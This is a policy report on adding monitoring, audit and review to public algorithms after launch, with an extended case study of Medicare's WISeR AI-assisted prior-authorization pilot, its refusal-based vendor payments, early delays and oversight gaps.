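# Adding oversight to public AI systems already in operation

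## What can be added to a public algorithm after launch

Public agencies in many countries use algorithms to make decisions about people or to help officials make them. An algorithm may be a short list of fixed rules or a statistical model fitted to past records. *Remedying Public-Sector Algorithmic Harms* (Bunnell, 2021) describes algorithms in New York City alone that schedule building inspections, decide who qualifies for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and assign children to schools. Mistakes in such systems affect many people at once. In Colorado, more than 900 errors in the state's benefits software produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions on Medicaid, food stamps and welfare.

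Agencies often start using an algorithm before anyone independent has checked how well it works. Even if the agency calls it a pilot, the algorithm is then affecting decisions about real people. Switching it off may leave the agency unable to get through its caseload. The usual response is to add oversight, such as monitoring, metrics, and rules for review or appeal, while leaving the core design as it is. How much this can achieve depends on which part of the programme is at fault.

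### Four layers of a programme

An algorithmic programme has four layers. The objective is the quantity that the system was designed, or its operator is paid under contract, to maximise. The model or rule turns information about a person into a score or a category. The decision process around the model or rule includes the cut-off score, the staff who read the results, the deadlines, and what happens to the person in the meantime. Remedies are what an affected person can get afterwards, such as reasons, an appeal or back payment.

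*From fair predictions to just decisions?* (2022) distinguishes the model from the decision process. A model estimates something the institution cannot observe yet, such as whether a borrower will repay, and the institution then uses its own rule to decide who gets a loan based on that estimate. Two agencies with different rules could therefore buy the same model and treat people quite differently.

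An imaginary town pays housing benefit to 10,000 households. Software scores every claim, investigators review the 1,000 highest-scoring claims, and the software vendor earns a share of any money the town recovers.

| Layer | In the town | What a change takes |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Recover as much overpaid money as possible | A new contract, new training data and in effect a new system |
| Model | A score from income, address and claim history | Dropping one input takes a fresh test; predicting a different outcome is redesign |
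| Decision process | Investigators open the top 1,000 claims and payments stop meanwhile | An instruction to staff, for instance to keep paying until they find an error |
| Remedies | A letter and 30 days to appeal | A better letter, a longer deadline, repayment with interest |

Some changes to a model are adjustments and others amount to a redesign, but there is no sharp line between them. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, argue that engineers must correct a deployed model while it is in use and on a short timetable, which rules out retraining it in full. That seems too strong for the town, which could keep the old model running for six months while the vendor trains another, although households would have to live with the old model in the meantime.

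The objective is harder to change. Recovered money is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the town presumably wants, which is for every household to get the right amount. A household that the town underpays adds nothing to the proxy. Even if the town doubles the time for appeals and puts a second reader on every file, the software will still rank claims by how much money the town could recover. Corrections to Robodebt, an Australian scheme for collecting welfare debts, ran into this limit. The objective can also be set outside the code. In WISeR, an AI-assisted pilot in which the American Medicare programme requires approval before certain treatments, much of it is in the vendors' contracts.

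### Monitoring, audit, evaluation and review standard

People use these words loosely. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), define monitoring as any type of measurement, possibly continuous, that takes place once a system is in at least partial working operation. A pilot therefore counts. They reviewed 87 papers, held three workshops with more than 250 participants, and sorted what they heard into six categories of monitoring. Applied to the town, the categories come out roughly like this:

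- Functionality: do high scores still pick out false claims as well as they used to?
- Operational: does the service stay up, and do its logs survive?
- Human factors: how do investigators read and use the scores?
- Security: can a claimant or an intruder game the software?
- Compliance: does the programme keep to the law and to its own rules?
- Large-scale impacts: what does it do to the wider population it touches?

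Rao and colleagues wrote mainly with generative AI in mind, though they regard the concepts as relevant to other kinds of machine learning. Their list has a weakness when applied to a public programme, because functionality monitoring measures whether a system still works as intended, not whether the intention is right. A town with the wrong objective could therefore pass every monthly check. The category that comes closest to assessing the objective is large-scale impacts, but the workshop participants were still asking how to define impact.

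Participants also asked how monitoring differs from an audit, which Rao and colleagues list as an open question. Vadlamani and colleagues use "auditing" for both and turn the six monitoring categories into six kinds of audit. Separate terms are more useful. Monitoring runs alongside the system, while in an audit, people who do not run the system examine a stated period against stated criteria.

Evaluating whether a programme does better than the alternative requires a baseline. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) lists questions for an organisation's leaders, including how much the system improves on existing baselines. A town that kept no record of its investigators' results before the software arrived cannot answer that question, and later monitoring cannot supply the missing record. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), writing about the most capable general-purpose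 models, uses the term "post-deployment assessment" for a comparison of real outcomes with the earlier risk analysis. That comparison is likewise impossible if nobody wrote a risk analysis.

A review standard is the written test a reviewer uses to judge whether a decision was correct, together with what must follow if it was not. The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, shows what happens without an agreed test. As Vadlamani and colleagues recount, the news organisation ProPublica found that the tool wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The developer answered that the tool met a different standard of fairness, calibration, which requires a given score to correspond to the same likelihood of reoffending in each group. Both claims could be true of the same data because the two sides were using different tests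 of fairness.

### Who can impose oversight

The agency can act fastest. It can write metrics into the contract, order a random check of files and change the letters it sends within weeks. But because it chose the system, it has a reason to conclude that the system works. An independent monitor measures performance and does not run the system, sell it or gain from its results. Inspectors general and national audit offices come close to this. They can usually demand records and publish their findings, but they seldom have the power to order a change.

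Legislatures can order a review or require an agency to disclose what it is doing. In 2017 the New York City Council became the first American legislature to pass an algorithmic transparency law, Local Law 49, which required a review of the city's automated decision systems. Bunnell judges that such measures have largely failed to produce substantive change.

Courts act when somebody brings a case, and they are most effective at ordering remedies. Michigan's software automatically cut off food assistance to anyone with an outstanding felony warrant and wrongly disqualified more than 19,000 residents. In *Barry v. Lyon* (2016), a federal appeals court held that the state had to provide notice and a fair hearing before it denied or ended such benefits. Courts are less effective at scrutinizing the model itself, because they have tended to protect vendors' code as a trade secret. Bunnell proposes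 a new independent commission in each state or city with power to make rules, hear cases and enforce its decisions.

Limited access also restricts oversight. Vadlamani and colleagues note that internal teams can usually inspect a model and its training data, outside auditors and regulators often get only part of this, and researchers and the public can do little more than compare inputs with outputs. An independent body with no right to see the records may be able to measure very little.

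### Why a live system is hard to measure

Before launch, testers can use old cases whose answers they already know, but after launch, the system's own choices determine which answers anyone will learn. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that one hopes to improve.

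In the town example, investigators open 1,000 claims and find that 200 are false, a hit rate of 20%. If another 300 false claims lie among the 9,000 that nobody opened, the software has led investigators to 200 of 500 false claims, or 40%. If there are only 20 among the unopened claims, it has led them to 200 of 220, or 91%. The town's records, including the hit rate on the monthly report, are the same in both cases.

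A random check can distinguish the two cases. If investigators open 300 of the 9,000 remaining claims at random, they should find about ten false ones in the bad case and fewer than one in the good case. The town can add this check without changing the model. But it means investigating about 290 households that did nothing wrong and that nobody had grounds to suspect. That burden is one reason an agency may prefer not to know which case it is in.

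The same records can mislead about differences between groups. Suppose the town has two districts, North and South, each with 5,000 claims, of which 250 are false. The software sends 800 investigations to North and 200 to South. One investigation in five finds a false claim in each district, so the files show 160 false claims in North and 40 in South. If the vendor now retrains the model on those files and treats every unopened claim as honest, a claim from North will appear four times as likely to be false as one from South, although the true rates are equal. Next year's list will probably include even more claims from North, and the new findings will seem to confirm the difference. Researchers call this a feedback loop.

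Meanwhile, the town has investigated 640 honest households in North and 160 in South. This is an outcome disparity, a difference between groups in how often a system selects, refuses or wrongly flags people. The town can easily measure the difference in selection because it knows whom it investigated. But it cannot determine from the selected files whether a difference in fraud justifies the difference in selection.

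Sometimes a decision based on a prediction changes the outcome. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) discuss a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. Doctors who trust the model give high-risk patients a follow-up appointment, and some then stay well. Suppose the model flags 100 people, 40 of whom would have returned without help, and the appointments prevent half of those returns. A monitor who simply counts returns will record 20 correct warnings instead of 40 and conclude that the model has got worse. For patients the model rates as safe, Feng and colleagues show that a simple count makes the model look more accurate than it is.

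A monitor can get data in two ways. It can observe what doctors do and adjust statistically for who got the appointment, which relies on assumptions, or it can assign appointments at random, which removes the doctors' choice from the comparison. Random assignment is cleaner, but a public agency may find it hard to defend when somebody's treatment or income is at stake.

Whoever monitors the system must also decide what should trigger an alarm. Average accuracy is easy to explain, but it can hold steady while the model gets worse for one group. Measuring accuracy within each group reveals this but requires more data. The strictest criterion Feng and colleagues consider is that the model should not be overconfident about any subgroup. This criterion is the most sensitive to change, but an alarm may mean either that the model has gotten worse or that it was never sound, and it may be difficult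 to tell which if the system went live without a baseline.

### Green's case against relying on human review

Lawmakers worried about a public algorithm most often ask for a person to check its individual decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 policy documents that do so. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

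Green objects that people are bad at overseeing algorithms. They tend to defer to automated advice, which psychologists call automation bias, and training reduces but does not eliminate this tendency. When they overrule the advice, they often do so in the wrong cases. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining the algorithm's output is a popular remedy, but it can make people trust wrong advice more.

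The evidence is mixed. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. He also concedes that better designs may help, such as asking officials for their own judgment before they see the score. He treats how much such designs can help as an open empirical question.

His larger complaint is that the human check creates a false sense of security and helps the institution avoid blame. An agency can promote an algorithm as more accurate than its staff, then respond to critics who point out errors by saying that staff can overrule it. If something goes wrong, the person closest to the decision gets the blame. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although by his own account the system was wrong 96% of the time.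 Even a perfect reviewer would leave the algorithm's objective unchanged. In the imaginary town, an investigator can throw out a bad score but has no say over how the vendor earns its fee.

Green would have institutions oversee the system as a whole. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to publish a justification showing that the use is not fundamentally unacceptable, that the decision does not depend too heavily on individual judgment, and that the algorithm is reliable enough for the stakes. The agency would also need experimental evidence that staff can oversee the algorithm. A democratically accountable body would then approve or reject its use. Cambridge, Massachusetts already has a similar rule that bars city departments from using surveillance technology until the city council approves it.

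Approval before adoption comes too late for a live system. When a council votes on software that already handles 10,000 claims, refusal is harder than it would have been before launch, because the old office may have lost its investigators and the contract may have years to run.

The reply is right about timing, but it weakens Green's proposal less than it seems to. An agency can still answer his questions after launch, and some become easier because it now has a record of what its staff did with the scores. Green himself wants agencies to keep tracking overrides after adoption and to check them for racial disparities. A late start does change what happens by default when an agency cannot make its case. Instead of being refused the system, the agency keeps it unless somebody has set a date or a result that ends the permission. *Toward Third-Party Assurance* also includes the question of what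 would cause an organisation to shut its system down, and an agency can still commit itself to an answer after launch.

A pilot offers another chance to add oversight. In *Beyond Model Readiness*, Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026) treat deployment as a series of separate decisions, from internal validation to a limited pilot to wider use, and ask at each stage whether the institution is ready for that scope. They drew on two projects in a large public education system, one of which used software that listens to children read aloud to spot early learning difficulties. Before that software could go beyond the pilot, internal reviewers required limits on who could see the risk scores, a comparison with existing screening, and a formal route for referring children to qualified staff. Legara and colleagues warn that human review becomes nominal without such staff. The system was already in use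 when the reviewers set these conditions, but they could still refuse the wider rollout.

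## Medicare's AI prior-authorization pilot: how it works and pays its vendors

Medicare is the American public health insurance programme for people aged 65 or over and some younger people with disabilities. In its traditional form, Original Medicare, doctors usually treat a patient first and send the bill afterwards. Private insurers often require prior authorization, which means that a doctor needs their approval before providing a service to be sure of payment. This is also routine in Medicare Advantage, the version of Medicare that private insurers run. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, began a wider test of prior authorization in Original Medicare, called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR).

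The pilot covers 13 services in six states, and a different technology company reviews the requests in each state. *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*, published by Financial Express, lists Cohere Health for Texas, Genzeon for New Jersey, Humata Health for Oklahoma, Innovaccer for Ohio, Virtix Health for Washington and Zyter for Arizona. The services include skin substitutes (coverings for wounds that will not heal), implanted nerve stimulators, epidural steroid injections for back pain, and kyphoplasty (a repair of fractured vertebrae). CMS excluded emergency care, inpatient-only services and any service whose delay would put patients at substantial risk. The pilot runs until the end of 2031, in two three-year agreement periods.

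CMS already employs regional companies, called Medicare Administrative Contractors, to process claims. They review a small percentage of claims before payment and handle prior authorization for certain services. According to a copy of the Congressional Record on congress.wiki (2026), CMS pays them for pre-payment reviews based on what the reviews cost. A WISeR vendor instead gets a share of the money Medicare saves when the vendor refuses a request. CMS is therefore testing prior authorization for these services, AI-assisted review and a new way of paying reviewers at the same time. If spending falls in the six states, a comparison with other states will not show which change was responsible.

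### One request, step by step

A doctor in Oklahoma who wants to implant a nerve stimulator in a patient with chronic pain can ask Humata Health for approval first, or operate and let Humata review the claim before Medicare pays it. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the agency's instructions to the vendors, describes both routes.

If she asks first, her office sends the patient's details, the diagnosis and procedure codes, and the supporting medical records. The office can submit the request through Humata's website, by fax, by post or through Medicare's document system, or send it to the regional contractor, which forwards it. The contractor also has to get a tracking number, which the office will need for its bill, from Medicare's claims system. This can take 24 to 36 hours.

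Humata first checks that the request is complete and within the pilot. For instance, if the patient's Medicare number is invalid, Humata dismisses the request without considering medical need, and the office has to send a new one.

Humata's software and staff then compare the records with Medicare's existing coverage rules, which WISeR does not change. Jeremy Friese, Humata's chief executive, said in Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics* that the company's computers can approve a request but never refuse one. A doctor or nurse makes the final decision on the rest. In CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*, Friese said that when the clinical data support approval, 88% of cases are approved immediately. On his figures, about one in eight approvable requests still waits for a person. He did not say how many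 of all requests the software leaves unapproved.

Friese and CMS declined to disclose the algorithm's logic. In Think Global Health's *AI driven pilot program delays access to care for Americans*, an anonymous engineer at one of the vendors said the AI performs much like the text-analysis software insurers have used for decades. He also claimed that CMS employees make the final decisions, but under the guide the vendors make them.

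Before a vendor refuses a request on medical grounds, one of its clinicians must confirm that the request fails the coverage rules. Medicare calls a refusal at this stage a non-affirmation. At Humata, the clinician sees only requests that the software did not approve, and could defer to the software, a tendency Green documented in people given automated advice. Vendors may also issue non-affirmations for technical errors or insufficient documentation, so a count of non-affirmations includes both treatment that breaks Medicare's rules and treatment whose paperwork fell short.

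CMS expects a decision within three days, or within two if waiting could endanger the patient's life or health. An approval lasts 120 days. Since April 2026, vendors have been able to approve part of a request, and CMS may pay them for the part they refuse.

If Humata refuses the stimulator, it must explain why in detail. The doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes, and when she does, she can ask for a peer-to-peer review, a conversation with a clinician on the vendor's side who has expertise in the condition. The conversation must lead to a decision, within 24 hours at most if there are complications.

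She cannot appeal until she has performed the operation and submitted a claim, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Before operating, she would have to give the patient written notice that Medicare may not cover the operation. The contractor would deny the claim without another medical review, and only then could she or the patient use Medicare's ordinary appeals process. *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026), by the health research organisation KFF, puts Medicare's average payment for a stimulator service at $17,200 in 2024. A clinic that wants to contest a refusal has to risk that much money first, or find a patient who will. Many doctors and patients will probably give up before they appeal.

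CMS will also deny or recover payment for associated services if the main service lacks approval, according to its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*.

In the other route, the clinic or hospital operates first and then submits a claim. The contractor suspends the claim and sends it to Humata, which asks for the medical records. The clinic or hospital has 45 days to supply them, and Humata has three days to decide once it has everything. If no records arrive, the contractor denies the claim. The patient doesn't have to wait for a decision before treatment, but the clinic or hospital buys and implants the device before it learns whether Medicare will pay.

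Doctors with a good record can eventually be exempted from both routes. To qualify, a doctor must submit at least ten requests in an assessment period, and the vendor must approve at least 90% of them. Vendors may lower the threshold but not raise it, and Virtix Health's *July WISeR Updates* (2026) gives 80% for Washington. Exemptions last at least a year, during which the vendor can ask for records on no more than ten claims. Vendors lose little income from exemptions, because a doctor who gets nearly everything approved generates few refusals for which CMS would pay.

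### The payment formula

CMS pays a vendor nothing for approving a request. For each refusal that qualifies, the payment is:

**Payment = B × (1 − D) × 25% × Q**

The table's last column shows the amounts for one refused stimulator. They use KFF's national average in place of the local benchmark, and the 10% discount is invented.

| Term | How CMS sets it | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| B, the regional benchmark | Average Medicare spending on an encounter with this service, from the previous 12 months' paid claims in the state, at current prices and without the patient's share | $17,200 |
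| D, the discount | Share of the state's 2025 claims for the service that contractors denied as medically unnecessary | $15,480 after a 10% discount |
| The payment rate | 25% for every service and state | $3,870 |
| Q, the quality multiplier | 100% for a quality score of 85 or more, 95% for 60 to 84, 90% below 60 | $3,870, $3,677 or $3,483 |

The discount excludes savings that the contractors were already achieving before WISeR. For pre-payment review, CMS replaces the benchmark with the amount of the denied claim and leaves the other terms unchanged.

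The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation that sued CMS for records about the pilot, reported that low quality scores reduce vendors' payments by only 5 to 10%. EFF relied on the vendors' data reporting guide, and the multipliers in the separate Participant Guide confirm its finding. For the stimulator, the worst possible score costs the vendor $387 out of $3,870.

A vendor can be paid for refusing only a first request, with an exception for requests that initially lacked certain data. It earns nothing for a refusal if it later approves a resubmission sent within 120 days, or if an appeal succeeds. CMS waits at least 120 days after each quarter before settling the vendor's payment. If an appeal succeeds after that, CMS takes the money back, usually by deducting it from the vendor's next payment. CMS may also advance half of a quarter's projected earnings before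 the resubmission period ends, without a quality adjustment, and correct the amount later.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes the rule as a single payment per patient for a given service, however many times the doctor resubmits. That short description omits the guide's 120-day limit, after which CMS treats another request for the same patient, doctor and service as new for payment purposes. A vendor could apparently refuse the same treatment again four months later and earn a second payment. It could also keep the first payment if the doctor's successful request arrived on day 130.

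CMS changed the payment method shortly before the pilot began on January 1, 2026. It issued a new version of the guide on December 23, 2025, to reflect Amendment No. 1 to the vendors' agreements, but the guide's version history gives no details of the change. According to a law firm's summary in the National Law Review, CMS withholds payment for up to a year after a resubmission and adjusts for quality annually, instead of the current 120 days and quarterly adjustment. In March 2026, EFF gave the vendors' share as up to 20% of the savings, instead of the current 25%. If these were the original terms, the amendment increased the vendors' share and sped up their payment.

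### When an extra refusal pays

Suppose a vendor has a high quality score and 900 refusals in a quarter that no resubmission or appeal has overturned, all for services of the same price. If refusing more requests lowers its score below 60, CMS cuts all its payments by 10%. With 100 extra refusals that stand, the vendor earns the equivalent of 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 full payments, the same as before. With more than 100, it earns more than before.

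In general, a vendor with N standing refusals earns more by adding k refusals, even after a 10% cut, when 0.9(N + k) > N, which means k > N/9. If its score falls only to the middle band, where the cut is 5%, it needs more than N/19 extra refusals, or 48 in this example. The cut stops growing below a score of 60, and timeliness and accuracy both count towards the score, so a vendor that has already lost 10% for being late faces no larger quality cut if its decisions are also wrong.

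That calculation is too favourable to refusing, because it assumes that every extra refusal stands and that refusing costs nothing. Doctors will get some of the refusals overturned. If only half of the extra refusals stand, the imaginary vendor needs more than 200 of them. It also has to pay the clinicians who read resubmissions and talk to doctors. Let p be the full payment for one standing refusal, s the share of extra refusals that stand, and c the average cost of handling an extra refusal. The vendor then gains when:

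**k(0.9sp − c) > 0.1pN**

If c is at least 0.9sp, the vendor cannot profit from extra refusals. CMS makes essentially this argument when it says that unlimited resubmissions at the vendor's expense encourage accurate first decisions. The argument is weaker for more expensive services. For the stimulator, p is $3,870, and if half of the extra refusals stand, handling each one would have to cost more than $1,740 to remove the gain. For an injection with a benchmark of $400 and the same discount, p is $90 and the limit is about $40, and the cost of a single conversation between two doctors could easily exceed that. The cost of resubmissions may therefore restrain a vendor that reviews injections, but it protects patients who need implants much less.

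CMS also has penalties outside the formula. It audits decisions, and it can demand a corrective action plan, withhold payment or remove a vendor from the pilot. Removal would cost a vendor far more than any quality adjustment. Suppose a vendor has ten quarters left in its first agreement period and could raise its income by 5% a quarter by refusing more requests. Ignoring expenses, a chance of about 1 in 100 each quarter of losing the contract would cancel that gain. The threat of removal could therefore deter vendors even if CMS seldom carried it out, provided they believed it would. They have some reason to doubt this, because each state has only one vendor and CMS would have to find a replacement while requests kept arriving.

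The agency's broader defence is that Original Medicare already creates the opposite incentive by paying doctors for each service, which can reward unnecessary treatment. Somebody has to check for it, and a reviewer with no stake in the result may not check very hard. But CMS could pay for reviews without paying for refusals, as it does with its regional contractors.

The defence is weakest where it relies on doctors to expose wrong refusals. CMS can pay a vendor for a refusal that no one outside the vendor has found to be correct. A doctor may decide that another resubmission is not worth the time, or a patient may go elsewhere. Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who has regular epidural injections, told CBS News that he might go to Kansas for future treatment to avoid the approval process. If a patient did that after a refusal, Medicare would pay for the injection in Kansas and could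 still pay the Oklahoma vendor for preventing it.

The benchmark has a similar flaw, because CMS counts the average cost of the refused service as money saved and subtracts nothing for the cost of any care that follows. Dorota Gribbin, a New Jersey physician, described a patient with back pain who went to hospital for more expensive care before the approval arrived. The vendor would earn nothing in that case because it approved the request, but if it had refused, it could have collected a share of a saving that did not exist. In the terms of the imaginary housing-benefit town, averted spending is a proxy for avoided waste, but refusing care that a patient needs also increases averted spending.

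CMS's own actuary warned that vendors had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used to Deny Medicare Patients Care*, an account of records obtained by EFF in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered. DLA Piper points to a precedent in which CMS paid auditors contingency fees, and the denials that followed created a large backlog of appeals.

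### The first months

CMS announced the pilot on July 1, 2025, and launched it six months later. The anonymous engineer called six months "a stupidly short timeline". CMS named the vendors on November 6, eight weeks before the start, and they began accepting requests on January 5 for services from January 15 onwards.

In September 2026 EFF published about 1,000 pages of CMS records from its lawsuit. The records show that Innovaccer, the Ohio vendor, warned CMS roughly a month before launch that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. The company blamed changing requirements and a lack of time for trials with doctors' offices. Since CMS would not postpone the start, Innovaccer planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready. In April some features were still unfinished or untested.

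Doctors in Ohio complained of long waits, even though automatic approval should have been quick. One respondent to a feedback survey in March reported cases that had waited more than a month and a half for a tracking number. An executive at an Ohio urology group estimated that requests took two weeks, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, which draws on a *Washington Post* investigation. Whether or not Innovaccer carried out its plan in full, a vendor can delay treatment without refusing any requests, because a doctor who wants assured payment needs the tracking number as well as the approval.

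Delays occurred elsewhere too. CMS had promised answers within 72 hours for requests sent through vendors' websites. Status reports from regional contractors in the first months show that vendors missed this limit for a significant number of requests, and one report mentions a request unanswered for 83 days. The contractors had no obvious reason to exaggerate, but they may have caused some of the delay themselves, since CMS had warned that requests sent through them could take longer than 72 hours.

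EFF also found that two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved, and CMS required it to submit a corrective action plan. By comparison, KFF counted 207,500 people who received any of the WISeR services in the six states in all of 2024, though one person can account for several refused requests if a doctor keeps resubmitting. The 20,000 also includes refusals that vendors may have reversed later, so it is not the number CMS will pay for, but it is still large for two states in one quarter.

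Federal and company officials estimated that 62% of requests in Texas won approval on the doctor's first try. Healthcare Dive, citing EFF's summary of the same *Washington Post* investigation, reported that the approval rate rose to 84% after human review. Out of every 100 requests, 22 were approved only after that review and 16 were never approved. Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly approved 92% of requests nationwide, but the comparison is rough because that figure covers a much wider range of services, and CMS chose the WISeR services for suspected overuse.

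How to read the 22 depends on what happened between the two stages. If the software only held those requests until a clinician approved them within three days, the process worked as CMS intended. If doctors had to resubmit them, more than half of the first refusals (22 of 38) were wrong or based on incomplete paperwork. The phrase "first try" suggests resubmission, while "human review" suggests the ordinary process. Cohere, the Texas vendor, says it uses its technology only to automate approvals, never to deny care.

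Doctors described errors that they thought came from AI. One in Arizona requested a neck injection for a patient and got a refusal about the mid-back. James Webb, an Oklahoma radiologist, recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, and the vendor refused the request because of numbness. Friese said he had not heard of any AI hallucinations at Humata. A hurried human reviewer could have made either mistake, and only the vendors' logs could show whether AI was responsible.

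The source of the mistake makes little difference to patients. Doctors who answered the Ohio survey described people crying in pain while they waited. WISeR delays left nearly 100 patients in the University of Washington's medical system waiting for epidural injections, according to an April report from Senator Maria Cantwell's office. Michael Edgerly, a veteran in Washington state who could not walk because of back pain, waited three weeks before Virtix refused a steroid injection, then another four weeks for approval. Fu's *New Medicare program using AI leaves WA patients in pain* describes an 83-year-old Seattle man who can barely walk 100 yards and whose back procedure stalled when one component was refused under the pilot.

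Reporters and campaigners tend to hear from people with complaints, so these accounts cannot show how common such harm was. But the delays did affect patients with severe pain, even though CMS had excluded services where waiting would pose a substantial risk. Clinics also had trouble getting paid. Webb reported delays of six to eight weeks for claims that Medicare should pay within 15 days, and an executive at Zyter acknowledged a payment backlog in Arizona going back to January. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre in charge of the pilot, said that the agency was resolving the backlogs and that WISeR aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care.

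### How much waste the pilot can reach

CMS has good reason to look for waste in these services. An unnecessary operation costs money and can cause pain, bleeding or infection. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services found that Medicare spending on skin substitutes had risen nearly 700% in two years and raised major concerns about fraud. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, has flagged kyphoplasty as overused. Sutton concedes that only a small percentage of providers commit waste, fraud or abuse. CMS uses exemptions to spare the rest, but the first exemptions took effect only in July 2026, so every doctor had to go through review in the first half of the year.

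The WISeR services cost Original Medicare $12.3 billion nationwide in 2024, according to KFF's analysis of Medicare claims. That was 5.3% of its spending under Part B, which covers doctors' services and outpatient care. Skin substitutes accounted for $10.3 billion of the total, or 83%. Spending on them had grown more than twentyfold since 2019, while spending on all the other WISeR services together rose by 6.6%, more slowly than Part B spending as a whole.

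Most of the growth came from price. The average payment for a service with skin substitutes rose about 820%, from $2,300 to $21,200, while the rate at which patients received them rose 84%. A reviewer can refuse a skin substitute that a patient does not need, but cannot change what Medicare pays for a necessary one.

On the day WISeR began, CMS separately introduced a national rate of $127.28 per square centimetre for most skin substitutes, compared with an average of $1,470 in 2024. CMS expects the new rate to cut spending on them by nearly 90% in 2026, without anyone reviewing requests. Because the vendors' benchmark uses current prices, the rate should also sharply reduce what a vendor earns for refusing a skin substitute. Vendors in some pilot states do not review skin substitutes, because CMS includes them only where a local coverage rule for them is in force.

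WISeR mostly affects patients with orthopaedic pain. Of the 1.1 million people nationwide who received one of the services in 2024, 86% were treated for such pain and only 9.3% received skin substitutes. By a rough calculation, the services would have cost about $3 billion nationwide that year if the new payment rate had applied and cut spending on skin substitutes by 90%. About a fifth of the people who use the services live in the pilot states, so if spending is distributed in the same way, the vendors are reviewing some $600 million of care a year. Preventing a tenth of that care would save $60 million. CMS would then pay the vendors up to a quarter of the savings, and would also pay the contractors for any additional appeals.

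KFF likewise expects a modest effect in the first year, and it describes prior authorization as one of the few tools insurers have for controlling the use of services. CMS has a case for trying it in some of the smaller categories. Use of nerve stimulators, for example, grew by 70% between 2019 and 2024, while their average price rose by only 7%. Review could curb that growth if many of the additional implants were unnecessary. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that doctors in the pilot states provided fewer of the targeted services in the first half of 2026, but the researchers could not tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

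## Adding independent monitoring to the Medicare pilot

CMS already audits its WISeR vendors' decisions against Medicare's coverage rules and scores each vendor on accuracy and timeliness. It also told applicants it would track requests, processing times, refusals, resubmissions and appeals, in a passage quoted in EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026). CMS could use those figures to estimate how many doctors gave up after a refusal, but not how many refusals were wrong.

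CMS is not an independent monitor. Although it takes no share of the vendors' payments, it designed the pilot, chose the vendors and will have to defend the outcome. Its audits check the vendors but not CMS itself.

### What the existing checks have led to

Besides cutting payments for low quality scores, CMS can ask a vendor for information or order a corrective action plan, in which the vendor says how it will fix a failure. EFF obtained requests for information or for corrective action plans that CMS had sent to four of the six vendors. According to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, CMS sent them in the pilot's first three months about late responses, technical failures and poor communication with doctors.

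Because CMS did not publish its order to Virtix, the vendor in Washington state, there was a public dispute about whether the order existed. In June 2026 Representative Suzan DelBene said that CMS had ordered the company to submit a corrective action plan for missing the 72-hour limit on decisions. Virtix told Healthcare Dive that it had received no such plan. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* later cited a report by the Seattle broadcaster KUOW on CMS's letter giving the order.

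Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) notes that CMS's findings concerned Virtix's lateness, not the accuracy of its AI. But Virtix was also refusing more requests than it approved. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New Report* puts approvals at 47% of one Washington contractor's decisions up to March 30. A high refusal rate doesn't prove that the refusals were wrong, but it is a good reason to check them. Pressure to meet the 72-hour deadline could also make accuracy worse, because the easiest way to answer faster is to spend less time on each file.

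| Check | Who does it | Is it public? | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of decisions | CMS | Lawmakers were still asking for the audits in June 2026 | Can lower a vendor's quality score |
| Accuracy and timeliness measures | CMS, using data from vendors and others | EFF obtained the guide to them by suing | Payment cuts of 5 or 10% for low scores |
| Information requests and corrective action plans | CMS | EFF obtained them by suing | Four vendors had to respond |
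| Status reports | Medicare's regional contractors | EFF obtained them by suing | Revealed missed deadlines |
| Count of treatments provided | University researchers | Yes | Found a fall in the targeted services |

Only the researchers in the last row are independent of the pilot. The regional contractors have no stake in refusals, but they handle requests and issue tracking numbers, so they report partly on their own work. CMS has also hired outside companies to evaluate and monitor WISeR, and EFF obtained copies of those contracts too. These companies can do honest work, but CMS sets their questions and may control what they publish.

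### What a lawsuit can and cannot reveal

On January 29, 2026, EFF filed a Freedom of Information Act request with CMS for the vendors' contracts, any audits, and any tests of their technology for accuracy, bias or hallucinations. CMS acknowledged the request in February but missed the legal deadlines for deciding whether to speed it up (ten days) and for giving a substantive answer (twenty working days). EFF sued on March 25.

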